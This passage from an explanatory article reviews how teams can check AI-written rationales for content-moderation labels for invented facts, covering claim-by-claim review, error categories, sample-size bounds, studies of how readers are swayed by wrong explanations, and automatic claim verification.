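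*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) recommends the opposite order for a different purpose. Its raters first saw a model's output without the source and judged whether they could understand it. The researchers found that withholding the source was crucial for strict judgements of clarity, presumably because someone who knows the source fills in what "they" or "the incident" refers to without noticing. A team can get both benefits if one person splits the rationale into claims without seeing the post and another reads the post before marking them.

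### One claim at a time

A rationale is free of invented facts only if every claim in it passes review. If each passing claim scores 1 and each failing claim scores 0, the rationale's score should be the minimum of its claims' scores. A reader's overall impression is closer to the average. When one claim in three fails, the minimum is 0 but the average is 0.67, so the reader may well approve the rationale.

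*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found this pattern in human judgements of summaries. Five open models scored each sentence in four benchmarks where people had labelled only whole summaries. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence scores than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the models.

Their manual check is more direct evidence. They looked for summaries that people had passed but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reread a sample and confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful to the source. Reviewers of rationales probably miss less, because posts are much shorter than news articles, but nothing in the study suggests that they catch every error.

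Sentences can also be too large a unit. When Zhang and colleagues split sentences further, they found the same averaging within them. For example, if an explanation says "asylum seekers recently moved into number 40", the post may mention the move but not asylum seekers. Smaller units also make reviewers more consistent. *LongEval* (2023) reports higher agreement among annotators who judged individual units of a summary than among those who rated the whole.

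If the prompt included an annotator's note, the reviewer has to see it too, or claims copied from the note will look invented. Having the reviewer copy out the words in the content or note that support each claim is slower than having them tick a box, but it catches claims that sound familiar but have no support, and it lets a second reviewer check the evidence.

Reviewers of meme explanations should check details such as the text on a label or who is pointing at whom, even when the explanation names the right objects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that models made considerably more mistakes about attributes and relations than about basic visual facts.

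### From the claims to the label

An explanation's claims can justify a label without being true, so these are separate questions. For *ExPO-HM* (2025), crowdworkers judged that a model's verdict on a meme followed from its rationale in 96% of cases for a baseline model and 100% for the improved one. When raters scored how well the rationales helped them understand why a meme was hateful or harmless, the baseline averaged 1.6 out of 4 and the improved model 2.2. A verdict can follow from a rationale that is unhelpful or false. In the bleach meme, for example, "harmless" would have been a sensible conclusion if the bottle had really held cough drops.

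The opposite failure, an attribution error, is also common. Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted three kinds:

- **Over-flagging** attributes harm to a harmless meme.
- **Under-flagging** finds no harm in a harmful one.
- **Mis-attribution** gives the right verdict but the wrong target or type of harm.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, explained memes without special tools, its three error rates averaged between 19% and 27% on four datasets. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the researchers counted any departure from the annotators' records as an error.

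If reviewers cross out the failed claims before judging this step, they won't count an invented event as support for the verdict. Sometimes this leaves no argument for the label. The rationale for "so did the nazis", for example, depends entirely on the claim that the author trivialises the Holocaust.

### Ratings and errors in three languages

Many teams rate rationales instead of listing the errors in them. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) uses meme rationales from GPT-4o that people had rated about 4 out of 5 on average for faithfulness, clarity, plausibility and informativeness. Such an average gives little information about invented facts, because it could mean that every rationale scored 4, or that three-quarters scored 5 and a quarter scored 1.

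Liartis and colleagues collected both ratings and errors. Their 18 volunteers came from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety, and first attended a workshop on the task. Three volunteers labelled each of the 1,600 tweets, of which 600 were in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek. The volunteers also reviewed the system's explanations for the tweets it flagged. One version of the system used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other used small models from the Llama family. Reviewers saw explanations from the two versions in mixed order.

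Reviewers rated each explanation's content and fluency from 1 to 5 and could also choose a problem from a list: "Irrelevant Information", "Too Vague", "Duplication of Information", "Incorrect Details", "Too Verbose" or "Other". In the table, precision is the share of flagged tweets that most annotators also considered hateful.

| Language | Model | Content | Fluency | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
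| English | Claude | 4.24 | 4.66 | 0.92 |
| English | Llama-based | 3.92 | 4.59 | 0.82 |
| French | Claude | 4.45 | 4.65 | 0.96 |
| French | Llama-based | 4.40 | 4.66 | 0.92 |
| Greek | Claude | 3.35 | 4.12 | 0.75 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 3.19 | 4.04 | 0.82 |

Liartis and colleagues attribute the low Greek content scores largely to false alarms. When the system wrongly flagged a tweet, it still had to justify the flag, and it gave irrelevant or incorrect information. False alarms can't be the whole reason, because the Llama-based version had the same precision in English and Greek, yet its explanations scored 0.73 points lower in Greek. The models' weaker Greek, which also shows in the fluency scores, and stricter raters may each account for some of the gap.

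The averages also don't show how uneven the English explanations were. For the Claude version, the content scores had a standard deviation of 1.27 in English and 0.67 in French. The two averages differ by only 0.21, but English reviewers probably gave many more very low scores.

Reviewers rarely chose "Incorrect Details", the category closest to an invented fact. In Greek, it made up 1.67% of the problems reported for Claude and 1.64% of those reported for the Llama-based model. Nobody chose it in English or French. The Greek percentages are consistent with one report per model, out of about 60 for each.

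Reviewers filled in this field only for explanations with low scores, so these figures are not error rates. A fluent, mostly correct explanation with one invented detail could score 4, and its error would go unrecorded. A reviewer who noticed an invented controversy might also reasonably label it "Irrelevant Information", which accounted for more than half of the problems in English and Greek.

### Fifteen researchers and one question about errors

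In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its classifications of abusive language. The participants then had an hour to review as many as they could of 70 texts with their explanations, and answered the same questions again. Their ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

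The explanations came from Flan-Alpaca, Flan-T5, mT0 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all small models that were already dated in 2024, so the drop is weak evidence about current models. There was also no control group, so some of the drop may come from spending an hour looking for faults.

Agreement among the participants was only fair (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38), which may be partly due to the task. Participants first judged a reference explanation, which the researchers had built from human annotations with a template such as "it contains the following hateful words". They did not accept 38.55% of these references as good explanations. When they accepted one, they rated on a three-point scale whether each model's explanation meant the same thing. Both an invented fact and a correct observation missing from the reference would lower that score.

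At the end, participants named the main error they had noticed. Four people named logical errors, three named vagueness, and two each named cultural bias, hallucination and irrelevant information. The published 13.33% for hallucination is therefore the share of participants who named it, two out of 15, not the share of rationales that contained it. The other 13 may also have seen hallucinations but considered another error more important or gave no answer. The categories also overlap, since the paper's discussion mentions hallucination as an example of a logical fallacy.

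Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether eight automatic metrics could replace the experts. Each metric scores how similar an explanation is to the reference. For example, BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, and BLEU counts shared sequences of words. For each metric, the researchers ranked the models by score and correlated that ranking with the experts' (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

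| Metric | Implicit Hate | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| METEOR | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The scores varied widely by metric. Flan-Alpaca's explanations were more than 70% similar to the references according to BERTScore and less than 20% according to METEOR, although both are supposed to capture meaning. BERTScore generally gave higher scores than the experts did, while the other metrics generally gave lower ones.

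BERTScore may be good enough to choose between models, but these correlations concern rankings of whole models, not individual explanations. An explanation with one made-up event can share almost all its words and most of its meaning with the reference, so reviewers still need to check high-scoring explanations by hand.

### Forty-five minutes to approve a reply

For the field experiment in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) built a system that looked for Polish tweets hostile to Ukrainian refugees and had GPT-4 write public replies, with summaries of relevant news articles in its prompt. A human verifier had 45 minutes to approve or reject each reply, because it had to appear while the tweet was still gaining views.

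The verifiers rejected 406 of 1,282 replies, or 31.7%.

| Reason for rejection | Replies | Share of all 1,282 |
|---|---|---|
| The original tweet was not harmful | 238 | 18.6% |
| Low quality | 91 | 7.1% |
| Off topic | 43 | 3.4% |
| False or unverified information | 16 | 1.2% |
| The cited article did not match | 15 | 1.2% |
| Controversial | 3 | 0.2% |

These replies argued against a tweet rather than explaining its label, but the review was similar. The 1.2% for false or unverified information probably underestimates the rate of invented facts. Each rejected reply is counted under only one reason, so a reply to a harmless tweet appears in the first row whatever else was wrong with it. A reply that cites an article for something the article does not contain also makes an unsupported claim. Of the 1,044 replies that the verifiers did not reject because the tweet was harmless, 31 (3.0%)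 either contained false information or cited the wrong article. This excludes any invented facts that the verifiers missed.

Stopping at the first fault makes sense when the aim is to block bad replies quickly. A team that also wants to measure how often its model invents facts should fully check at least a random sample of the rejected replies.

### Choosing an error list

Each of these lists suits its original purpose, but only some keep invented facts apart from other faults.

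| List | Categories | Where an invented event would go |
|---|---|---|
| Liartis and colleagues | Irrelevant, vague, duplicated, incorrect, verbose, other | "Incorrect Details" or "Irrelevant Information" |
| Di Bonaventura and colleagues | Logical errors, vagueness, cultural bias, hallucination, irrelevant information, other | "Hallucination", perhaps "Logical Errors" |
| Podolak and colleagues | Harmless tweet, low quality, off topic, false information, wrong article, controversial | "False or unverified information", unless another reason came first |
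| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Unsupported visual facts; over-flagging, under-flagging, mis-attribution | No clear place, since it is not a visual fact |

For rationales about content labels, four types cover most of what a reviewer needs to record: invented content, invented context, invented intent or target, and attribution error. Vagueness, repetition and excessive length belong in a separate field, so that a reviewer can mark the same rationale as both made up and too long.

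Reviewers should assign an error type to each claim with an error rather than to the whole rationale. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of errors in Arabic answers from one model, assigns types to individual passages because a single answer can contain different errors, such as a wrong name and a fabricated source. Its scheme has five broad types and 22 narrower ones, which is probably more than most moderation teams can apply consistently.

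Reviewers find it easier to agree that something is wrong than on what kind of error it is. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an audit of AI agents in industrial workflows, compared a model's judgements with those of human annotators. In 32 cases both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. The study notes that two qualified reviewers can legitimately disagree over whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference. If both reviewers of a rationale agree that a claim has no support, the team can usually act on that without settling the type of error.

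### Settling disputes

A team should check early that its reviewers understand the categories in the same way. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators marked the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. The researchers considered this sufficient to let each annotator work alone from then on.

The percentage of claims on which reviewers agree can be much less informative when invented facts are rare. If two reviewers each mark 5% of claims as unsupported at random, they will agree on average on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the claims. The trial batch should therefore include plenty of unsupported claims, and the team should count how often both reviewers marked the same ones.

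*HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers, provides a model for the later stage. Two experts split 200 passages that a detector had flagged, and took every apparent hallucination and every uncertain case to a senior colleague. Only 11 cases were left after discussion. This procedure protects against false alarms, but nobody rechecks the passages that the first expert clears. A team more worried about missed inventions should also send a random share of the passed rationales to a second reviewer.

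The information a second reviewer sees matters as much as the choice of reviewer. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two adjudicators reread summaries where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or both disagreed with the benchmark's human label. Neither adjudicator saw the other's decisions, and they agreed on 87.8% of cases in one dataset and 83% in the other. When both models contradicted the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% and 87% of cases, respectively.

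The original labels may well have been wrong that often, but the adjudicators saw the models' written reasons, and people tend to adopt suggestions. We therefore can't tell from the study whether better evidence or persuasion led to their decisions. To avoid this, a second reviewer should first see only the post, the supplied context and the disputed claim, without the first reviewer's mark. The two can then compare their reasons, as Atasoy and colleagues had their adjudicators do in a second round.

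### How many rationales to read

A clean sample does not prove that the rest is clean. Suppose a share *p* of all rationales contain at least one invented fact. The chance that a random sample of *n* rationales contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

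If a reviewer finds no invented facts in 20 rationales, the number that Nghiem and Daumé reviewed per dataset for HateCOT, the upper bound on the share of rationales containing them is 13.9%. The reviewer therefore cannot rule out that one in eight contains an invention. For 160 rationales, the bound is about 1.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*, the number of rationales reviewed.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every invention. If they catch only a share *s*, the sample puts a limit on the inventions they *would notice*, and the true bound is larger:

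upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *s*

At *s* = 60%, the bound for 20 clean rationales rises from 13.9% to about 23%.

| Rationales read, none with an invention found | Bound if reviewers catch all | Bound if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 23.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 160 | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 498 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

To claim that fewer than 1% of its rationales contain an invented fact, a team has to read 299 rationales with perfect reviewers, or 498 with reviewers who catch 60% of inventions, and find none. If the team finds one, even perfect reviewers would need to read 473 rationales in total for the same bound. The team should fix the sample size in advance, because reading until the result looks good makes the bound meaningless.

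The 60% is only an example, and a team has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate. One way is to add invented facts to rationales that have already passed a careful check, mix these into the ordinary work, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted inventions, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%. At 45%, the sample needed for a 1% bound grows to 665. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own, which tend to fit the post well, so the true catch rate could be lower still.

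The unit in these calculations is the rationale. Reading 60 rationales with five claims each yields 300 claims, but these are not independent observations, because a model that misreads a post may make several related errors about it. The target error rate also depends on the unit. If 1% of claims are invented and errors are independent, about 4.9% of five-claim rationales contain at least one invented claim.

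### Sampling by label, language and difficulty

A simple random sample can be large enough for a statement about the whole collection but too small for statements about small groups within it. If one post in ten is labelled hateful, a sample of 299 contains about 30 hateful posts, and 30 clean rationales can only establish a bound of 9.5% for that label. A team that needs a 1% bound for each label has to read 299 rationales per label.

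Splitting the review sample by label makes sense when the model has to defend labels that may be wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that models attributed harm to harmless memes more often than they overlooked harm, so rationales that call a post harmful deserve closer review when the label is in doubt. Splitting by language is advisable whenever the system works in more than one. In the study by Liartis and colleagues, an average over all three languages would have hidden how poorly the Greek explanations did. A 1% bound for each of three languages requires 897 clean rationales in total.

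Difficulty is hard to define, but some kinds of posts are known to cause problems. Participants in the survey by Di Bonaventura and colleagues noticed errors especially with sarcasm and self-deprecating humour. In the Polish experiment, GPT-4 often went off topic when a tweet contained a video, image or link it could not read. Posts that annotators disagreed about and replies without their thread are also good candidates for manual review.

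Oversampling difficult posts finds more errors for the same effort, but the raw error rate then overstates the problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows the correction. Experts looked for missed errors in 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. They drew 11 from a group that judging models had disputed and 89 at random from the rest. The disputed group made up only 11 in every 300 accepted claims, so the researchers weighted the two error rates accordingly:

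estimated miss rate = (289/300) × rate in the random group + (11/300) × rate in the disputed group

If the experts had found four errors, all in the disputed group, simple pooling would have given 4%, while the weighted estimate would have been (11/300) × (4/11), or 1.3%. The study reports that pooling would also have overstated its own miss rate about threefold.

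## Whether people notice a wrong explanation

Reviewers who follow a checklist look for errors, but most people read a rationale for other reasons. A moderator wants to decide what to do about a post, and a user wants to know why a platform flagged it. If these readers reliably noticed invented facts, a platform could let a few through and rely on people to catch them.

Experiments give little reason to expect people to notice a wrong explanation. People often follow one, especially if it argues for only one answer and they have nothing to check it against. This evidence is indirect, however, because the experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers or labels, not whether they noticed invented facts about a post.

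### 2,400 people rate 100 tweets

Wang, Hee and colleagues, from whose GPT-3 explanations the tweet about banning Nazis came, ran the largest of these experiments. They used 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators had labelled each post. They drew 25 tweets from each possible split of the votes between "normal" and "hateful", so the annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets.

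GPT-3 explained the tweets in response to three kinds of prompt. The first asked directly why a tweet was hateful or why it was non-hateful. The second added an instruction to think step by step. The third asked only for the tweet's context. With the first two kinds, GPT-3 wrote a rationale for each label on every tweet, so one of the two always supported the wrong label.

Respondents in the United States saw a tweet alone, with one rationale, or with two that argued opposite sides. This made eight versions of each tweet. Three people rated each version for hatefulness from 1 to 5, for a total of 2,400 ratings, one per respondent. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the ratings without a rationale.

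| Rationale shown | Mean for non-hateful tweets | Mean for hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct, arguing "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Direct, arguing "non-hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Direct, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, arguing "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step by step, arguing "non-hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82* | 4.05 |

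Direct rationales for the wrong label raised the mean rating for non-hateful tweets by 0.48 and lowered the mean for hateful tweets by 0.39. Showing both sides left the means almost unchanged.

Step-by-step rationales for the wrong label had smaller effects, which may be due to chance. Wang, Hee and colleagues suggest that readers found these convoluted arguments unsound, but their own soundness ratings don't fit that explanation well. On hateful tweets, the step-by-step rationale for "non-hateful" scored 2.88 out of 5, while the direct rationale, which did change people's minds, scored 2.35.

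The soundness ratings are also the closest the study comes to testing whether readers recognise a bad explanation. Readers did so for hateful tweets, rating direct rationales 3.70 when they argued for the right label and 2.35 when they argued for the wrong one. For non-hateful tweets, they rated rationales for the wrong label higher (3.49 against 3.14). Some of the non-hateful tweets contain slurs that the original annotators had excused because of the context, which makes it easier to argue that they are hateful.

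The study measured how persuasive one-sided arguments were. The researchers didn't ask respondents to point out unsupported claims, so we can't tell from the results how many they would have found.

### The 20% figure

Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that the explanations could cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They treated ratings of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", and counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of the three respondents who saw an explanation differed from the majority of the three who saw none.

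These were different people, and different people disagree about hate speech whether or not they read a rationale. Suppose each respondent has the same probability *q* of giving the more common verdict on a tweet. The chance that a panel of three reaches that verdict is

*m* = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

and the chance that two separate panels reach different verdicts is 2*m*(1 − *m*). If nine in ten people agree about a tweet, two panels will differ 5% of the time. If only seven in ten agree, they will differ 34% of the time. A collection with equal numbers of both kinds would show about 20% "misclassified" tweets even if nobody had read any explanation.

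The values of *q* are made up, but half of the tweets did come from those with split votes. Individuals are inconsistent too. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which lay raters often changed their opinion of a post's toxicity over time without new information.

The study's other results suggest that much of the 20% is ordinary disagreement. Many verdicts still changed when people read direct rationales for both sides, although the mean ratings moved by no more than 0.02. With the context rationales, many hateful tweets switched to "non-hateful", yet the mean rating of hateful tweets rose slightly. A second panel without rationales would have shown how many verdicts change anyway. The shifts in the means are better evidence that wrong rationales persuade people, because they are based on whole groups of ratings and are too large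 to plausibly be due to chance.

### Explanations that people do not finish

Pairs of step-by-step rationales led to fewer changed verdicts than pairs of direct ones, but they averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the direct pairs and 28 for the context rationales. Some of the step-by-step pairs ran past the bottom of a phone screen. Wang, Hee and colleagues recorded whether people scrolled, and 69 of the 300 respondents who received these pairs (23%) did not scroll to the end.

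The argument for "hateful" came first, so someone who stopped early may have read only that side. When the researchers left out the 69 ratings, the number of misclassified tweets fell further. That drop may overstate the benefit of reading to the end, because people who scroll are probably more careful in general, and removing ratings leaves some tweets with fewer than three votes.

A two-sided explanation works as intended only if readers see both sides. On a small screen, this means placing two short arguments next to each other, or at least showing the first sentence of each before readers have to scroll. The order should also vary, so that the same label doesn't always benefit from coming first.

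### Snapchat moderators and planted errors

Professional moderators know their policy well and may be harder to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues tested 25 of them, all from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule they supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation. The structured explanations highlighted parts of the post and tagged each with its role, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison".

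The explanations came from human annotations because the best available model for producing them was too inaccurate. The researchers planted errors in a fifth of the structured explanations. For half of these, they took posts that broke no rule and altered the tags to make the posts seem to break one. For example, one post quotes an insult to women and answers it with "Shut up". Without the tag that marks "Shut up" as disagreement, the insult appears in the explanation as the author's own. The other half were hateful posts with a wrong explanation, such as one that named the wrong target.

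Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. General descriptions of the rule saved no time. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. All three had received the structured explanations first, so they may have been slower because they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

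Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the faulty items. For the hateful posts with wrong explanations, this is weak evidence that moderators noticed the errors, because "violation" was still the correct answer whether or not they believed the explanation. The harmless posts are a better test, since believing the explanation there would have led to a wrong decision. With 25 moderators and 80 such posts in each setting, a large effect would probably have been visible.

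The study did not measure detection either. Calabrese and colleagues told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, though in the survey afterwards some complained about inaccuracies. The planted errors also assigned wrong roles to words from the post, which moderators could see in their original sentence. The results may therefore not apply to free-text rationales, which can be read without looking at the post.

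### Which errors people catch

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged whether difficult claims were true, with 16 people in each condition. Some read explanations by GPT-3.5, which had received relevant passages from Wikipedia. When the explanation reached the wrong answer, readers were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw the claim alone. Readers also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they weren't more suspicious of the wrong ones.

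People who did reject a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave the same two places. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance.

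Readers rarely get such a warning when the context is invented. A made-up controversy contradicts neither the tweet nor the rest of the rationale, and may even make the rationale more coherent by supplying a reason for the tweet. Readers are therefore probably worse at noticing invented context than wrong answers. Invented content should be easier to catch, at least if the post is on the screen and the reader looks at it.

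Some results are more encouraging, although newer models have not removed the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who read the model's explanations reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, the best result of any group. They still failed to recover from more than half of the errors, even though LSAT questions contain the text readers need to check an argument.

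In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay participants did a fact-checking task with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. They could easily check each verdict by opening two source documents in the same window. Participants used the model's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% when it was wrong. It made no significant difference whether they read an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or neither.

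The 35.7% looks low next to the other studies, but the alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which did not commit participants to an answer. Choosing that option does not show that someone found the error. One participant did describe finding errors, saying, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Explanations also reduced checking. Participants without an explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%) than those with one (55% or 57%, depending on the type). A moderator who has read a fluent rationale may likewise feel less need to look at the thread. Still, participants checked far more than people in the earlier studies Warren and colleagues cite, where only 10–28% clicked on links to outside sources.

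### One side, both sides or neither

In several experiments, arguments for both sides protected people from the AI's wrong answers but had some drawbacks when the AI was right. The most relevant experiment concerns reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires platforms to let users report illegal content. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built an imitation of Facebook's reporting form and asked 450 people in Germany to choose the section of German law that a post broke.

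A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested section with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several sections. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another. When the advice was wrong, 46% of those who saw one suggestion still chose the right section, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides.

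The single suggestion was already highlighted on the form, while the two-sided version highlighted nothing, so removing the recommendation, rather than the arguments themselves, may explain part of the improvement. Two-sided arguments helped most when the wrong section was a close neighbour of the right one, which was also the kind of mistake that misled people most. They did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and the median decision time rose from 204 to 236 seconds.

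In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern. They gave 25 people per condition eight hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. People accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers when an explanation supported them and 46.9% when it gave both sides. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could account for the gap.

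The next table gives the share of correct decisions in the three experiments that tested both formats. The last column shows the AI error rate above which the two-sided format would produce more correct decisions overall. If that format gains *g* points when the AI is wrong and loses *l* points when it is right, the break-even error rate is *l*/(*g* + *l*).

| Study | AI wrong: one side | AI wrong: both sides | AI right: one side | AI right: both sides | Break-even error rate |
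|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 46.0% | 74.0% | 86.7% | 82.0% | 14% |
| Palod and colleagues | 42.0% | 53.1% | 74.0% | 67.7% | 36% |
| Si and colleagues | 35% | 56% | 87% | 73% | 40% |

These rates are rough, and the loss of 4.7 points in the first row was not statistically significant. They also count all mistakes equally, whereas a platform may care more about wrongly removing a post than about missing one that should be removed. But they suggest that two-sided rationales make most sense for doubtful posts, where the model is often wrong. For a post with an explicit threat, a second argument mostly takes extra time.

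Another drawback of two-sided rationales is that one of them has to defend the wrong label, which makes the model more likely to invent facts. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when it argued against the claim, but wrote that he ranked third when it argued for the claim. Some readers believed the false ranking. Showing both sides can therefore reduce the influence of invented facts while increasing their number, so both rationales need checking.

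The simplest alternative is to show no rationale. A moderator then decides from the post and the policy, but loses any useful background a good rationale would have added. A notice to the person who wrote the post can't leave out the rationale, because its purpose is to give a reason. Arguments for both sides would also be confusing there, since the platform has already made its decision. A notice therefore needs a rationale whose claims somebody has checked.

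### What to put beside a rationale

The display can hide the rationale until the moderator has given a verdict on the post. Warren and colleagues call this "cognitive forcing". It had only a modest effect on the veterinary radiologists, but it takes little extra time when posts are short. In the study by Liartis and colleagues, the volunteers who gave lower ratings to explanations of wrong flags had also labelled tweets, and some commented that explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. People who have thought about the posts themselves may thus recognise an argument for the wrong label, but this finding gives less reassurance that they would notice an invented detail in an argument for the right one.

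The full post should stay visible, with the words that support each claim next to that claim. But in the experiment by Si and colleagues, when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it along with ten Wikipedia passages were right 43% of the time, against 54% for people who saw the passages alone. The passages averaged 188 words each, though, so people had far more to read than in a typical post.

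Quotations can also make a wrong explanation more convincing. Participants in the same study often said they believed GPT-3.5 because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. *HoT* (2025), which has models highlight the facts they use, includes a case where the highlights were accurate but incomplete. Asked about a passage on an American football game, a model highlighted field goals of 46 and 19 yards but missed one of 37 yards. It answered "2", and users accepted the answer.

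A program should therefore verify each quotation before anyone sees it, and the display should leave a visible gap next to any claim that has no quotation. In the rationale about the Nazi tweet, the gap would be next to the "recent controversy". The gap would show readers that something was missing, so they would not have to notice this themselves in a fluent paragraph. None of these experiments tested such a layout. Gaps will also appear next to some fair inferences, so moderators would need to know that a gap is a reason to check the claim and does not prove an error.

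### Raw reasoning from guard models

Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and a platform could also display that text. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models that anyone can download and run with their own policy. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company warns that this reasoning can contain "hallucinated content", including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. OpenAI did not directly optimize the reasoning during training, so that people can study how the models interpret policies.

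The report does not say how often such hallucinations occur. It does give hallucination rates of 82% and 90% for the two models on SimpleQA, but those are for trivia questions answered without internet access, so they don't show what share of posts the models would misdescribe.

On the download page for the larger model, OpenAI says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners and is "not intended for exposure to general users", but also advertises access to it as a way to gain "increased trust in policy decisions". The experiment by Palod and colleagues is a reason to be careful with that trust. People who read DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning accepted more of its correct answers than people who saw only the answers (75.0% against 60.4%), but they were no better at spotting errors and accepted wrong answers about as often (54.0% against 54.2%).

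OpenAI's advice would allow a platform to show moderators the raw text, because they are safety practitioners. But the raw text is more useful to the people who maintain the system, who can search it for misread rules and compare it with the policy. A moderator who has only seconds to decide about a post is better off with a short rationale whose quotations a program has already checked.

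## Checking claims automatically

People can review only a sample of rationales, and a string match shows only that a quotation is genuine. To check everything else a rationale states, a program has to compare meanings, so it needs another model. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, described a way to do this for answers about photographs, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues later applied to rationales about memes. It has four steps:

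1. A language model splits the answer at its punctuation marks and sorts the pieces into descriptive and interpretive ones. "A man holds a white bottle" describes a picture, while "he seems to be joking" interprets it.
2. A language model breaks each descriptive piece into atomic claims: there is a man, there is a bottle, the bottle is white, the man holds the bottle.
3. A verifier, in this case a model that can read images, compares each claim with the picture and answers yes or no.
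4. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

For a text post, the verifier compares each claim with the words of the post instead.

Jing and colleagues compared the output with human annotations. ChatGPT sorted 90.7% of the pieces correctly. The best of seven verifiers, an open model called LLaVA-1.5, was right about 85.1% of the claims. The final scores correlated at 0.48 with people's judgements of the answers, compared with 0.20 for the best older metric. That may be high enough to compare models over many answers, but not to trust the score of a single answer. The pictures were everyday photographs and included no memes.

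The sorting step suits photographs better than content labels. It leaves interpretive pieces unchecked because a picture can't confirm an opinion about it, but in a rationale about a post, those pieces often contain the inventions. For example, the procedure would skip "The author hopes to turn the neighbours against them" as an interpretation, although the intent may be invented. GPT-3's sentence about a recent Twitter controversy could also count as interpretive, because it explains the tweet. A team that checks rationales should therefore test the interpretive pieces separately instead of dropping them.

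The supported share can also mislead, because an average can hide a single invented event and a model can raise its share by saying less. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not penalise missing facts, and suggest reporting it alongside answer length.

The check can also run in both directions. One judge prompt in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) calls for splitting the reference answer into claims as well, and looking for each one in the answer under review. In moderation, the same method would show whether a rationale mentions the slur or threat.

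### Entailment models and model judges

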